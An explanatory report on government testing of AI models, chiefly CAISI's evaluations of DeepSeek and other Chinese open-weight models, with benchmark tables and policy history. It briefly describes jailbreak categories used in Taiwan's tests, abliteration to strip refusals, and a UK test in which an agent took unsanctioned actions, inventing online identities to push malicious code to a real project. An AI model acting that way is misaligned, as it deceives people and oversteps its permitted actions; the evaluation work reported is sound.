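# Government evaluations of released AI models: the US tests of DeepSeek and other Chinese open-weight models

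## How governments test AI models before and after release

A government evaluation of an AI model is a set of tests run by a state body to learn what the model can do, how well it resists attack and how easily people can use it to cause harm. The two main state evaluators are the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Their first joint tests, in 2024, were of unreleased American models, and the developers cooperated. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of models that anyone could already download and run, made by DeepSeek, a company in the People's Republic of China (PRC). Evaluations of models from two more Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, followed. All the testing agreements that CAISI has announced are with American companies. It needed no agreement to test the Chinese models, which affects how the tests work,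 what they can miss and what can follow from a bad result.

### Two evaluators without powers of compulsion

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the standards agency of the US Department of Commerce. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, and since autumn 2026 its official name has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its tasks, which include making voluntary agreements with developers and running unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, above all in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. It also has orders to assess both American and "adversary" AI systems.

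The British government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in early 2025. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) states that the institute is not a regulator, will not make release decisions and will not designate any system as "safe". Its scope included open-source systems from the start. UK AISI reports funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Its US counterpart, CAISI, gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, according to an Associated Press story that ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

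Neither body can stop a release or compel a developer to hand over a model. In the United States, President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 asks developers of the most capable models to give federal agencies access to a new system up to 30 days before other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, receive it. Participation is voluntary, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The order expressly disclaims any authority to create a licensing or preclearance requirement, according to the law firm Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*.

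Britain is in a similar position. AI minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament on 8 July 2026 that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach, and that UK AISI already receives early access to "recent core frontier models" (frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their day) from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). *Safety first?*, by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, cites earlier reports that three of the four major developers had failed to give UK AISI the early access it had requested to their latest models. Narayan's list suggests that access has improved, though his wording may not cover every new model. In July 2026 the institute still wanted a regulator that could compel access and set conditions for release,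 as MLex reported in *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

Governments can still have some power over a model after its release. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Trump administration required Anthropic to suspend access to one frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. Another part of the government, not the testers, held that power, and it works only on a model that the developer still controls.

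### Benchmarks, weights and safeguards

Most of the numbers in these evaluations come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. For example, the company Scale AI worked with the US centre to develop DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or bad purposes. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on it, and the best answered roughly 67% correctly, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

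Test questions leak into models' training data, and a model trained on them or on close copies scores better than its ability warrants. Evaluators therefore keep some tasks private, and a set of these is called a held-out benchmark. In CAISI's PortBench, for example, a model is given a working command-line program and must rebuild it in another programming language. Its score is the share of hidden test cases that the new version passes.

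The second distinction is between open-weight and closed-weight models. A model's weights are the very large set of numbers fixed by training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its weights from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, and run or alter them. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is a closed-weight model, which customers can use only through a service that OpenAI or a partner runs.

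Closed-weight models usually have two layers of protection against misuse. Model-level safeguards are trained into the weights by the developer, so that the model refuses harmful requests, such as one for malware to break into a company's network. System-level safeguards are filters and monitors that a provider runs around the model, such as a separate program that detects and blocks questions about growing a dangerous pathogen before any answer reaches the user.

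Downloaded weights include only the safeguards trained into the model, and users can remove even those. One method is abliteration, which edits the weights so that the model stops refusing requests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) therefore treats its misuse results as a lower bound, since they measure only what a user can get by clever prompting. Hosting also matters for the comparisons with American models. A firm that hosts GLM-5.2 for customers can add its own filters, so a test of the weights alone describes a self-hosted copy and may describe a commercial service badly.

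### Before release: testing by agreement

In pre-deployment testing, an outside body tests a model before its public release, under an agreement with the developer. The US institute announced its first two agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. The agreements gave NIST access to major new models both before and after release. By the end of that year, the US and UK institutes had jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The institutes published their results in November and December 2024, in each case after the model had gone on sale.

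CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. By then it had renegotiated its older agreements to fit the Commerce Secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The agreements provide for evaluation before release, assessment afterwards and joint research, and they allow work in classified environments. NIST says they are meant to support information-sharing, voluntary product improvements, and a clear understanding in government of AI capabilities and international competition in AI.

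When developers give CAISI early access to a model, they frequently provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards. If a model refuses to write an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), evaluators can't tell whether it could write one, and an attacker may find a way past the refusal. The evaluators therefore want to measure the most the model can do first, and can test the strength of its safeguards separately.

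Tests of this kind carry risks, whether or not the model is already on sale. In late July 2026 UK AISI ran 122 cyber tests on agents, which are models that can use tools and act over many steps. It gave them internet access and turned off the providers' cyber filters. It recorded 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of the tests, 17 by agents based on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. One Mythos agent invented online identities and tried to persuade the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code. The attempt failed, and eWeek reports that UK AISI found no real-world harm. Because of the altered set-up, the results are limited evidence of what happens when ordinary customers use the models.

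The testers then share their findings privately with the developer. Specialists from across the US government can take part in an evaluation and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group that CAISI convenes. The institutes also test safeguards. In autumn 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI described how CAISI and UK AISI had attacked their protections with deep access to the systems. *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, by the lawyer Tom Whittaker, summarises this work. UK AISI said it aimed to teach governments about the risks and help the developers strengthen their security. A tester who can see how a filter works will find holes much faster than an outsider would, and the developer can close them before launch.

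The public sees little of this testing. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations under its agreements, some of them on unreleased advanced models, but NIST has announced the results of only a few. According to the Congressional Research Service, the early agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI had no provision for public transparency. In a second, even less public process under Executive Order 14409, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, uses a classified benchmark to designate "covered frontier models". Officials completed the framework in August, but Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the public still did not know, among other things, which models it covered, what the thresholds were or who the trusted partners were. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity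 Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds that customers will not learn which tests the agencies ran or what counted as a pass.

There is a good argument for keeping evaluation results secret, since a published list of what a model can attack would help attackers. But secrecy also excludes people who might notice a mistake. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it, with no outside check. She proposes that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on developers for money, act as independent assessors with cleared staff. This would allow independent review while keeping the results secret.

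### After release: download, host, check, publish

Post-release evaluation covers any model that the public can already use. Evaluators still test a closed-weight model through the developer's service, but they can test an open-weight model without the developer's involvement. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 describes this procedure in unusual detail.

CAISI first downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and installed them on cloud servers it controlled. It sent no requests to Z.ai's service or to any other company that hosts the model. The evaluators therefore knew exactly which model they were testing, and Z.ai could not treat their requests differently from anyone else's. However, the results may not match what a customer of Z.ai's service would see, and CAISI warns of this, especially for the security and safeguard tests.

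CAISI then made decisions that a developer would normally make. Z.ai had released the weights at 16-bit precision, but CAISI ran them at 8 bits because Z.ai itself seemed to serve that version to users. This compression saves memory but can reduce accuracy. CAISI followed Z.ai's recommendations for settings such as the length of text the model can handle.

A mistake at this stage would make the model look weaker than it is, so CAISI checked its installation against Z.ai's published scores. It reproduced them on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and AIME 2026, a mathematics competition. Both tests use single questions, so this check, though sound, could miss a fault that appears only when a model uses tools over hundreds of steps.

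CAISI's notes show that small choices in how a test is run can affect a model's scores. On the mathematics benchmarks, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai that mainly specifies the answer format, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. CAISI's results on SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of repairs to real software, tend to be lower than other evaluators'. CAISI attributes this to differences in prompts, in the software that lets the model use tools, and in budget.

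The budget caps how much text a model may read and write during one task. CAISI measures it in weighted tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word. Output counts in full. All input counts at 2%, including text the model rereads at each step, and new input counts for another 23%. If a model writes 200,000 tokens and reads ten million, one million of them new, it uses 200,000 + 200,000 + 230,000 = 630,000 weighted tokens. That exceeds the limit of 500,000 for SWE-Bench Verified but is well within the one million allowed for PortBench. A model that works slowly and rereads a lot will do worse under this cap than it would for a user willing to wait and pay for more tokens.

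Publication needs nobody's permission. CAISI printed Z.ai's claims next to its own findings and openly disagreed with one of them. It was also quick. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 and the assessment bears the date of 8 July, 22 days later. (It also quotes a market value for Z.ai "as of July 17", so either CAISI revised the text or one of the dates is wrong.)

### What each kind of test can find

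| | Pre-deployment testing | Post-release evaluation of open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Through the developer, often to a version with safeguards reduced | A full copy of the weights, on the evaluator's servers |
| Consent | Necessary; the developer can decline | Unnecessary |
| Timing | Before launch, under time pressure | Days or weeks after launch, when users already have the model |
| What a bad result can change | The model, its filters, the launch date or the range of customers | Decisions by buyers, agencies and other governments; perhaps the next version, but no copy already downloaded |
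| Who controls publication | The government, within the terms of the agreement; much stays private or classified | The government alone |
| Typical errors | The tested version differs from the one on sale; too little time to draw out full ability; outsiders cannot check | Wrong precision, prompt or budget; no account of a host's own filters; inflated scores on public benchmarks |

CAISI documents the errors in the right-hand column fairly well. Those on the left are mostly inferred from the set-up, because the tests leave so little public record. Both kinds of test can also underestimate a system, so a test that fails to bring out an ability does not prove that the ability is absent. The British government acknowledged this when it founded its institute.

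Only pre-deployment testing can find a danger while the developer can still act on it for every user. It is also the only way to examine a closed-weight model with its filters switched off, or to see a model that the developer may never release. What it cannot reach is a developer who declines to take part. The American framework of August 2026 leaves out open models as well, according to Campus Technology, so for most Chinese models a test after release is the usual way for the US government to learn anything first-hand. (The joint US-UK test of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, before its weights were out, is an exception.)

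Testing open weights has advantages that the other method lacks. Any laboratory with enough computing power can download the same files, rerun the public benchmarks and dispute the government's results. The developer also cannot quietly change the model between the test and publication. An evaluator could also remove the model's refusals, as a determined attacker would, and measure what it can then do. CAISI chose to leave the model-level safeguards active in every model it tested, so its figures for GLM-5.2 do not show how dangerous the model could be without them.

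CAISI also used both methods in the same report. To compare raw ability, it ran Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with their system-level safeguards disabled, which the public versions do not allow. To compare resistance to misuse and attack, it turned the filters back on for the released American models and tested the Chinese ones with no added filters, as they would run on a user's own machine. Both choices are defensible, but the American side of the first comparison depends on the companies' cooperation. An outsider can download GLM-5.2 and rerun its part of that test but cannot rerun the American part.

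## January to September 2025: DeepSeek's release and the order to test Chinese models

DeepSeek is an AI company in Hangzhou owned by the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer. On 20 January 2025 it released a free chatbot app running its new model R1, a reasoning model like OpenAI's o1 (Jackson 2025, *DeepSeek Is Plagued With Security Issues*). The app sent users' questions to DeepSeek's servers in China. Because R1 is open-weight, people could also download it and run it without any connection to DeepSeek. Official warnings in 2025 often failed to distinguish the app from downloaded copies, although most of their evidence concerned only the app.

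### Why R1 alarmed governments

According to *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, R1 suggested that China had nearly caught up with American AI companies. DeepSeek also claimed to have built its AI more cheaply, with less energy and without high-end chips. That claim unsettled the stock market because it implied that some of the American companies' supposed advantages might not exist. It was also awkward for the US government, which restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China to keep its lead. Some observers spoke of a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957, according to an article on a Kaohsiung City Government website in Taiwan. In September 2025 CAISI disputed both the near parity and the low cost.

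Downloads of DeepSeek's models from model-sharing sites rose by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. R1 was released in January, so part of that growth may reflect a low starting point, and download counts don't show how many people run a model. The Czech cyber security agency, NÚKIB, counted at least 20 Chinese state-owned enterprises and almost 20 car-industry companies that had adopted DeepSeek's products or signed partnerships with it by July. Some of the car companies were joint ventures with Western brands.

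### Bans without a test

Within about two weeks, Taiwan's digital ministry told government agencies, public schools, state-owned companies and operators of critical infrastructure not to use DeepSeek, as Chin reported in *Government agencies banned from using DeepSeek, digital ministry says*. The ministry's notice, *DeepSeek Prohibited in Government Agencies to Prevent Cybersecurity Risk*, says that DeepSeek is a Chinese product and may send data across the border. The legal basis was a 2019 rule on products that endanger national cyber security. Jackson attributes the early bans in Australia, Italy and Taiwan to vulnerabilities that researchers had found, but the Taiwanese notice mentions no vulnerability or test.

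A ban of this kind can still be reasonable. If a government worries that officials will type confidential material into a service whose operator must answer to Beijing, it needs to know where the servers are and what the law there requires, not how often deceptive prompts work on the model. But such a ban is not evidence about the model, although later documents sometimes treated it as evidence.

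### Checks on the app and its data

South Korea's National Intelligence Service (NIS) examined the app and announced on 9 February 2025 that DeepSeek collected keyboard input patterns that could identify individuals, communicated with Chinese companies' servers, used all input as training data and gave advertisers unlimited access to user data. Reuters reported the announcement in *South Korean spy agency says DeepSeek 'excessively' collects personal data* (The Edge Malaysia, 2025). Asked about the South Korean restrictions, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said that Beijing would never ask a company to collect or store data illegally.

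The NIS also looked at DeepSeek's answers. The app called kimchi a Korean dish when asked about its origin in Korean, but said it came from China when asked in Chinese, and Reuters got the same result. The Asia Business Daily's *Kimchi Origin* adds that DeepSeek described the Dano holiday as a traditional Chinese festival when asked in Chinese. These two selected examples show that the language of a question can change the answer, but it would take a larger set of questions to show how often that happens.

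*South Korean intel agency warns against DeepSeek privacy risks* (Kim, 2025) reports that South Korea's National Intelligence Service (NIS) warned against using "open-source large language model DeepSeek-R1". The agency's privacy findings, however, were about the app's keystroke logging, data sharing with advertisers and use of servers in China. None of these would affect someone running the downloaded weights on a disconnected machine.

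South Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, acted next. New downloads of the app stopped there later in February, though the website stayed open, Nover reported in *South Korea halts downloads of DeepSeek*. In April the commission found that DeepSeek had transferred personal information to companies in China and the United States without users' consent when it launched in South Korea in January, Lee and Yim (2025) of Reuters reported. The finding concerned DeepSeek's conduct under a specific law and does not depend on the quality of its model.

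The Czech agency NÚKIB published the fullest reasoning in its *Warning Regarding Certain Products of the Company DeepSeek* (2025), dated 9 July. It rated the threat "High" on two main grounds and required operators of critical information systems to take that rating into account in their risk management.

The first was Chinese law. A 2017 statute requires every organisation in China to support the state's intelligence work, and rules from 2021 require manufacturers to report security flaws to a ministry within two days of finding them and forbid them to tell foreigners. The second was a technical analysis of the mobile app by NÚKIB and its partners. The iPhone version had a protection against unencrypted traffic switched off and sent some device data unencrypted. It also used an outdated encryption method with the keys written into the code, where an attacker could find them. The Android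 version was open to several known attacks, including one that puts a fake login screen over a genuine app. NÚKIB also noted that DeepSeek had declared in its December 2024 privacy policy that it collected keystroke data, but dropped this from the February 2025 version, which came out in the same month as the NIS warning.

NÚKIB distinguished DeepSeek's app from its model weights more clearly than the NIS had. Its warning exempts DeepSeek's open models when they run locally and cannot reach the company's servers. The warning includes censorship as additional context, outside its formal justification.

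One of NÚKIB's arguments is weaker. By April 2025 ten countries and territories had taken measures against DeepSeek, among them India, Canada and a group of American states that NÚKIB counts as one. NÚKIB took this as a sign that governments had identified the risk objectively. But Taiwan, also on the list, cited the product's origin and where the data might go, so at least one of the ten didn't base its measures on a finding about the product.

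### Tests of the model's behaviour

In February 2025 Taiwan's National Institute of Cyber Security, a state body separate from the digital ministry, tested a downloaded copy of DeepSeek's model. It reported the results in *DeepSeek AI 離線下載模型資安測試報告* ("Security test report on the DeepSeek AI offline download model"). The institute wrote 500 jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse, and recorded how often the model resisted each type.

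The model did worst when the attacker wrote the beginning of a forbidden text and left the model to continue it. It resisted 20–32% of these attempts, and in one example it explained how to set off explosives at a concert. It resisted 40–50% of requests disguised as program code, 50–58% of role-play attempts, and 50–82% of attempts in which the attacker posed as an administrator or supervising authority.

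The institute does not name the version it tested or explain the ranges, and DeepSeek had published R1 in several sizes. It also gives no scores for other models, so a reader can't tell whether DeepSeek was unusually weak or typical of open-weight models at the time. It compares DeepSeek unfavourably with Meta, which offers a separate filter, Llama Guard, to people who download its models. That is a fair comparison of what the companies supply, but users have to install the filter, and a Meta model running without it would lack that protection too.

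The institute advised against using DeepSeek for anything, partly for reasons that a jailbreak test cannot assess, such as the chance that the company's prices would rise. In March its vice president, Kung Hua-chung, described the 500 test prompts to reporters. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that the institute said restrictions would be necessary only if the software was sending Taiwanese people's data to Tencent or ByteDance.

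Taiwan's main intelligence agency, the National Security Bureau, combined both kinds of check in an inspection it announced on 16 November 2025, after CAISI's first report. It inspected the Chinese apps DeepSeek, Doubao (ByteDance), Yiyan (Baidu), Tongyi (Alibaba) and Yuanbao (Tencent). Inspectors used a published government standard for mobile software to check 15 security indicators, such as access to location data and the collection of screenshots. Tongyi violated 11, Doubao and Yuanbao 10 each, Yiyan nine and DeepSeek eight, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan warns of biases, data breach in Deepseek, other Chinese AI* (2025). DeepSeek was nevertheless the only one of the five that Taiwan had banned from government devices.

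The bureau assessed the apps' content using ten indicators from Taiwan's Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Center. All five apps stated that Taiwan is not a country, and they avoided terms such as "human rights" and "Tiananmen Square Massacre". The bureau also found that they would readily write inflammatory or defamatory material and that in some circumstances they could be used to run code remotely on another computer, the Taipei Times reported on 17 November 2025. The published accounts give examples of this content but not its frequency, and they include no results for non-Chinese apps. The inspection shows that the five apps broke the standard, but not that they were worse than their Western rivals, since many popular apps collect location data.

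By 20 November a deputy digital minister, Isabel Hou, had told legislators that all government agencies were barred from using AI applications developed in China, according to that day's Taipei Times. Estonia's foreign intelligence service, Välisluureamet, wrote in its next annual report, *Hiina tehisaru moonutab maailmapilti* (2026), that DeepSeek hides important information about Estonian security and inserts Chinese propaganda into its answers.

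Members of the US Congress were promoting a No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act. When CAISI's evaluation came out, Representative Darin LaHood said he hoped it would bring the bill more support from both parties, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025).

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The US body that would do the testing changed its name and duties between R1's release and that evaluation. The Biden administration had set up the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023. The institute was to understand and define the inherent risks of AI systems and offer guidance on reducing them, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025). Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* adds that it was to publish safety benchmarks, bring companies and researchers together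 in a consortium, and develop standards for transparency, robustness and reliability.

On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security" and promised that the new centre would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation". The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) lists the centre's new duties.

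CAISI kept its predecessor's voluntary agreements with developers, guidelines and evaluations of dangerous capabilities. But the department narrowed the risks in those evaluations to "demonstrable" ones, and its list does not include the words "transparency", "robustness" and "reliability".

Three of CAISI's new duties were unrelated to the old institute's general concern with risk. CAISI was to assess the capabilities of American and "adversary" systems, the adoption of foreign AI and the state of international competition. It was to look for security flaws, backdoors (hidden triggers that make a system misbehave) and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems. It was also to represent American interests abroad, resisting foreign regulation it considered unnecessary and working to secure "US dominance" of international AI standards.

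Commentators disagreed about how much the change mattered. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described the centre's primary role as "more or less the same". In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Chris MacKenzie, speaking for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the continuation of the institute's core mission. Carvao (2025), writing for the Harvard Kennedy School, saw a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competitiveness. FedScoop's reading holds up well for pre-release testing of American models, since the agreements survived. But its list of continuing duties leaves out the assignments on foreign systems, which led to the DeepSeek evaluation.

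The second renaming, in 2026, changed far less. President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). Apart from that term, the list of duties on NIST's page is almost word for word the one from June 2025.

### What the Action Plan ordered

On 23 July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, a list of "recommended policy actions" for federal agencies. AGORA, Georgetown University's archive of AI policy documents, holds the text as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). Three of the actions concern foreign models, and they appear in different chapters with different purposes.

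The first, in a chapter on free speech, directs CAISI to research frontier models from the PRC and, "as appropriate", publish evaluations of how closely they follow Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) links this to the growing popularity of Chinese models. The second, in a chapter on national security, repeats the June duties nearly verbatim and adds critical infrastructure as an area to check for vulnerabilities and foreign influence. The third gives CAISI a role in collecting and distributing intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects, alongside the intelligence agencies and the Department of Energy.

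Some of this work concerns ordinary safety. A hospital or power company would want to know whether a model contains a backdoor or will obey instructions planted in an email, wherever its developer is based. Assessing the state of international competition concerns rivalry between countries, and an official worried about losing the lead could find a perfectly safe Chinese model the most troubling result.

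The other assignments serve both safety and competition. Capability matters for safety because a model that can find flaws in software is useful to attackers, and CAISI's side-by-side scores also rank American models against "adversary" ones. Adoption is a market statistic that is also needed to estimate harm, since a model that is easy to hijack does little damage if nobody runs it. The White House had a further interest in adoption. Elsewhere in the Plan it argues that open-weight models could become global standards and that the United States therefore needs leading ones "founded on American values".

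Censorship is the hardest to classify. Anyone relying on a model for history or news has reason to care whether it leaves things out, and the Taiwanese and Korean examples suggest that DeepSeek's answers sometimes did follow Beijing's line. Yet while CAISI could measure the political slant of Chinese models, the Plan did not tell it to publish an equivalent test of American ones, except as a point of comparison. For American models, the White House chose a purchasing rule that the government should contract only with developers whose systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias".

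CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek on 30 September 2025, 69 days after the Plan. In the accompanying release, NIST wrote that the Plan "directs CAISI to conduct research and publish evaluations of frontier models" from China. The Plan's instruction to publish is narrower, covering only talking points and censorship, and only "as appropriate". The comparison of capabilities and adoption comes from the national security chapter, which doesn't mention publication, and the Plan does not require a comparison of prices. The Commerce Department therefore had to produce some kind of comparison with American models, but could decide how much of it to publish.

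## September 2025: what the US report on DeepSeek found about capability, cost and use

CAISI's evaluation of 30 September 2025 compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. According to Axios, it was the first comprehensive assessment of DeepSeek against leading US models published by a government agency. Commerce Secretary Lutnick concluded that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". CAISI's scores support this on hacking tasks and, less strongly, on programming, but the two sides were close on general knowledge. In a table CAISI published that December, DeepSeek's best model beat the only open-weight American model in the comparison on six of eight benchmarks.

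### Seven models and 19 benchmarks

The DeepSeek models were R1, from January 2025; R1-0528, an update from May; and V3.1, from August. V3.1 was about six weeks old when the evaluation came out. Goldman (2025) reported in *China's DeepSeek quietly releases an open-source rival to GPT-5* that DeepSeek had optimised V3.1 for Chinese chips and priced it to undercut OpenAI. The American models were OpenAI's GPT-5, the smaller and cheaper GPT-5 mini, and gpt-oss, along with Anthropic's Opus 4. Of these four, only gpt-oss is open-weight.

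Thirteen of the 19 benchmarks measured performance. The others covered security and censorship, where DeepSeek's models did much worse than the American ones. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* (2025) lists public tests of software engineering, general knowledge and competition mathematics. CAISI added private tests it had built with universities and other federal agencies.

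*DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that CAISI ran the models from their weights rather than through the developers' services. That can be true only of the open-weight models, which are DeepSeek's and gpt-oss. The DeepSeek scores therefore do not cover the app, which had prompted most of the official warnings earlier in the year.

In December 2025 CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, published by NIST as *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, reprinted scores for all seven models except GPT-5 mini. The table below gives them as percentages of tasks solved. They match any scores Ticong quotes from the September report for the same tests.

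| Benchmark | Type of task | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 | DeepSeek R1-0528 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | Exploiting known flaws in real software | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 36.0 | 26.7 |
| Cybench | Hacking-competition challenges | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 35.5 | 16.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing real software | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 44.6 | 25.4 |
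| MMLU-Pro | Questions in many academic subjects | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 | 87.5 |
| MMMLU | Similar questions in many languages | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 | 81.9 | 82.7 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 81.3 | 72.6 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics competition | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 | 87.6 | 75.0 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics competition | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 73.3 | 58.3 |

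The first three benchmarks require a model to work as an agent, using tools over many steps, and scores vary far more on them than on the knowledge tests. On MMLU-Pro, fewer than five points separate the best model from the worst, so that test can hardly show which model leads. DeepSeek also improved quickly on the agent tests. Between January and August, its score rose from 25.4 to 54.8 on SWE-bench Verified and from 16.7 to 40.0 on Cybench.

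### What "over 20% more tasks" means

According to NIST's summary, the best American model "solves over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model" in software engineering and cyber tasks. Based on the scores, the 20% appears to be relative to the number of tasks DeepSeek solved, though it could easily be mistaken for a gap of 20 percentage points.

On SWE-bench Verified, Opus 4 solved 66.7% of the repair tasks and V3.1 solved 54.8%, a gap of 11.9 points. Opus 4 therefore solved about 22% more tasks than V3.1 (66.7 / 54.8 ≈ 1.22). The table below applies the same calculation to all eight benchmarks and adds the gap between gpt-oss and V3.1.

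| Benchmark | Best US model | Its lead over V3.1, in points | Extra tasks solved, relative to V3.1 | gpt-oss minus V3.1, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | Opus 4 | 30.0 | 82% | +5.5 |
| Cybench | GPT-5 | 33.5 | 84% | +9.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Opus 4 | 11.9 | 22% | −12.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | Opus 4 | 1.2 | 1% | −3.5 |
| MMMLU | GPT-5 | 5.5 | 7% | −4.5 |
| GPQA | GPT-5 | 7.6 | 10% | −8.1 |
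| SMT 2025 | GPT-5 | 5.6 | 6% | −3.9 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | GPT-5 | 14.3 | 18% | −4.7 |

The American lead was largest in the two cyber tests. According to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*, the full report gives a range of 20% to 80% for software engineering and cyber together. That fits the table, where SWE-bench Verified is near the bottom of the range and the cyber tests are at the top. NIST's summary quoted only "over 20%", which understated the strongest result in the report. Tom's Hardware overstated the lead by writing that American models generally outperformed DeepSeek by 20 to 80%, when the lead on the knowledge and science tests was 10% or less.

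The "best US model" also changes from test to test, which affects the size of the US lead. If GPT-5 were the comparison throughout, the lead on SWE-bench Verified would be 15%, which is below NIST's figure. Opus 4 scored lower than V3.1 on GPQA and on both mathematics competitions. Using the highest American score on each test is a fair way to measure what the best American AI could do on a given task, but it is less useful to a customer, who usually chooses one model for many tasks. The report also compares the best of two American companies with a single Chinese one, leaving out other Chinese developers such as Alibaba and Moonshot, so Lutnick's description of it as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" was too broad.

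Agent tests are also the most sensitive to how the evaluator sets them up. CAISI attributed differences between scores on SWE-bench Verified partly to tools and token budgets, as it later did for GLM-5.2. According to Daily Security Review, CAISI also cited chance and variations in the test set, and developers' own scores tended to be higher. V3.1 might have done better with a larger token budget or with tools closer to those its developers used. That could explain part of the 12-point gap on software repairs, but it seems unlikely to explain gaps of 30 points or more on both cyber tests.

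Eric Hartford, who develops open models with their refusals removed, attacked the report in a blog post, *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. He objects that nobody outside the government can reproduce or check results from private benchmarks. He is right, and any held-out benchmark has this drawback. The objection doesn't affect the main finding, because the cyber gap appears on CVE-Bench and Cybench, which anyone can run. Hartford also writes that DeepSeek's models did "slightly worse on certain benchmarks". That is fair for MMLU-Pro but not for Cybench, where GPT-5 solved nearly twice as many challenges as V3.1.

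### The American model that people could download

Most of the American lead came from closed-weight models. In CAISI's comparison, gpt-oss was the only American model that people could run on their own servers, which they might need to do if their data must stay in-house.

DeepSeek's best model, V3.1, scored higher than the open American model, gpt-oss, on six of the eight benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair, V3.1 solved 29% more tasks than gpt-oss (54.8% against 42.6%). By NIST's measure, this lead was wider than the best American model's lead over V3.1 on the same benchmark. V3.1 also led gpt-oss on all the knowledge and mathematics tests, by smaller margins of 3.5 to 8.1 points.

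Both exceptions were cyber tests. gpt-oss solved 15% more tasks than V3.1 on CVE-Bench and 24% more on Cybench. This result is awkward for anyone worried about attackers who download a model to avoid a provider's filters, because the open-weight model best at hacking, among those CAISI tested, was American.

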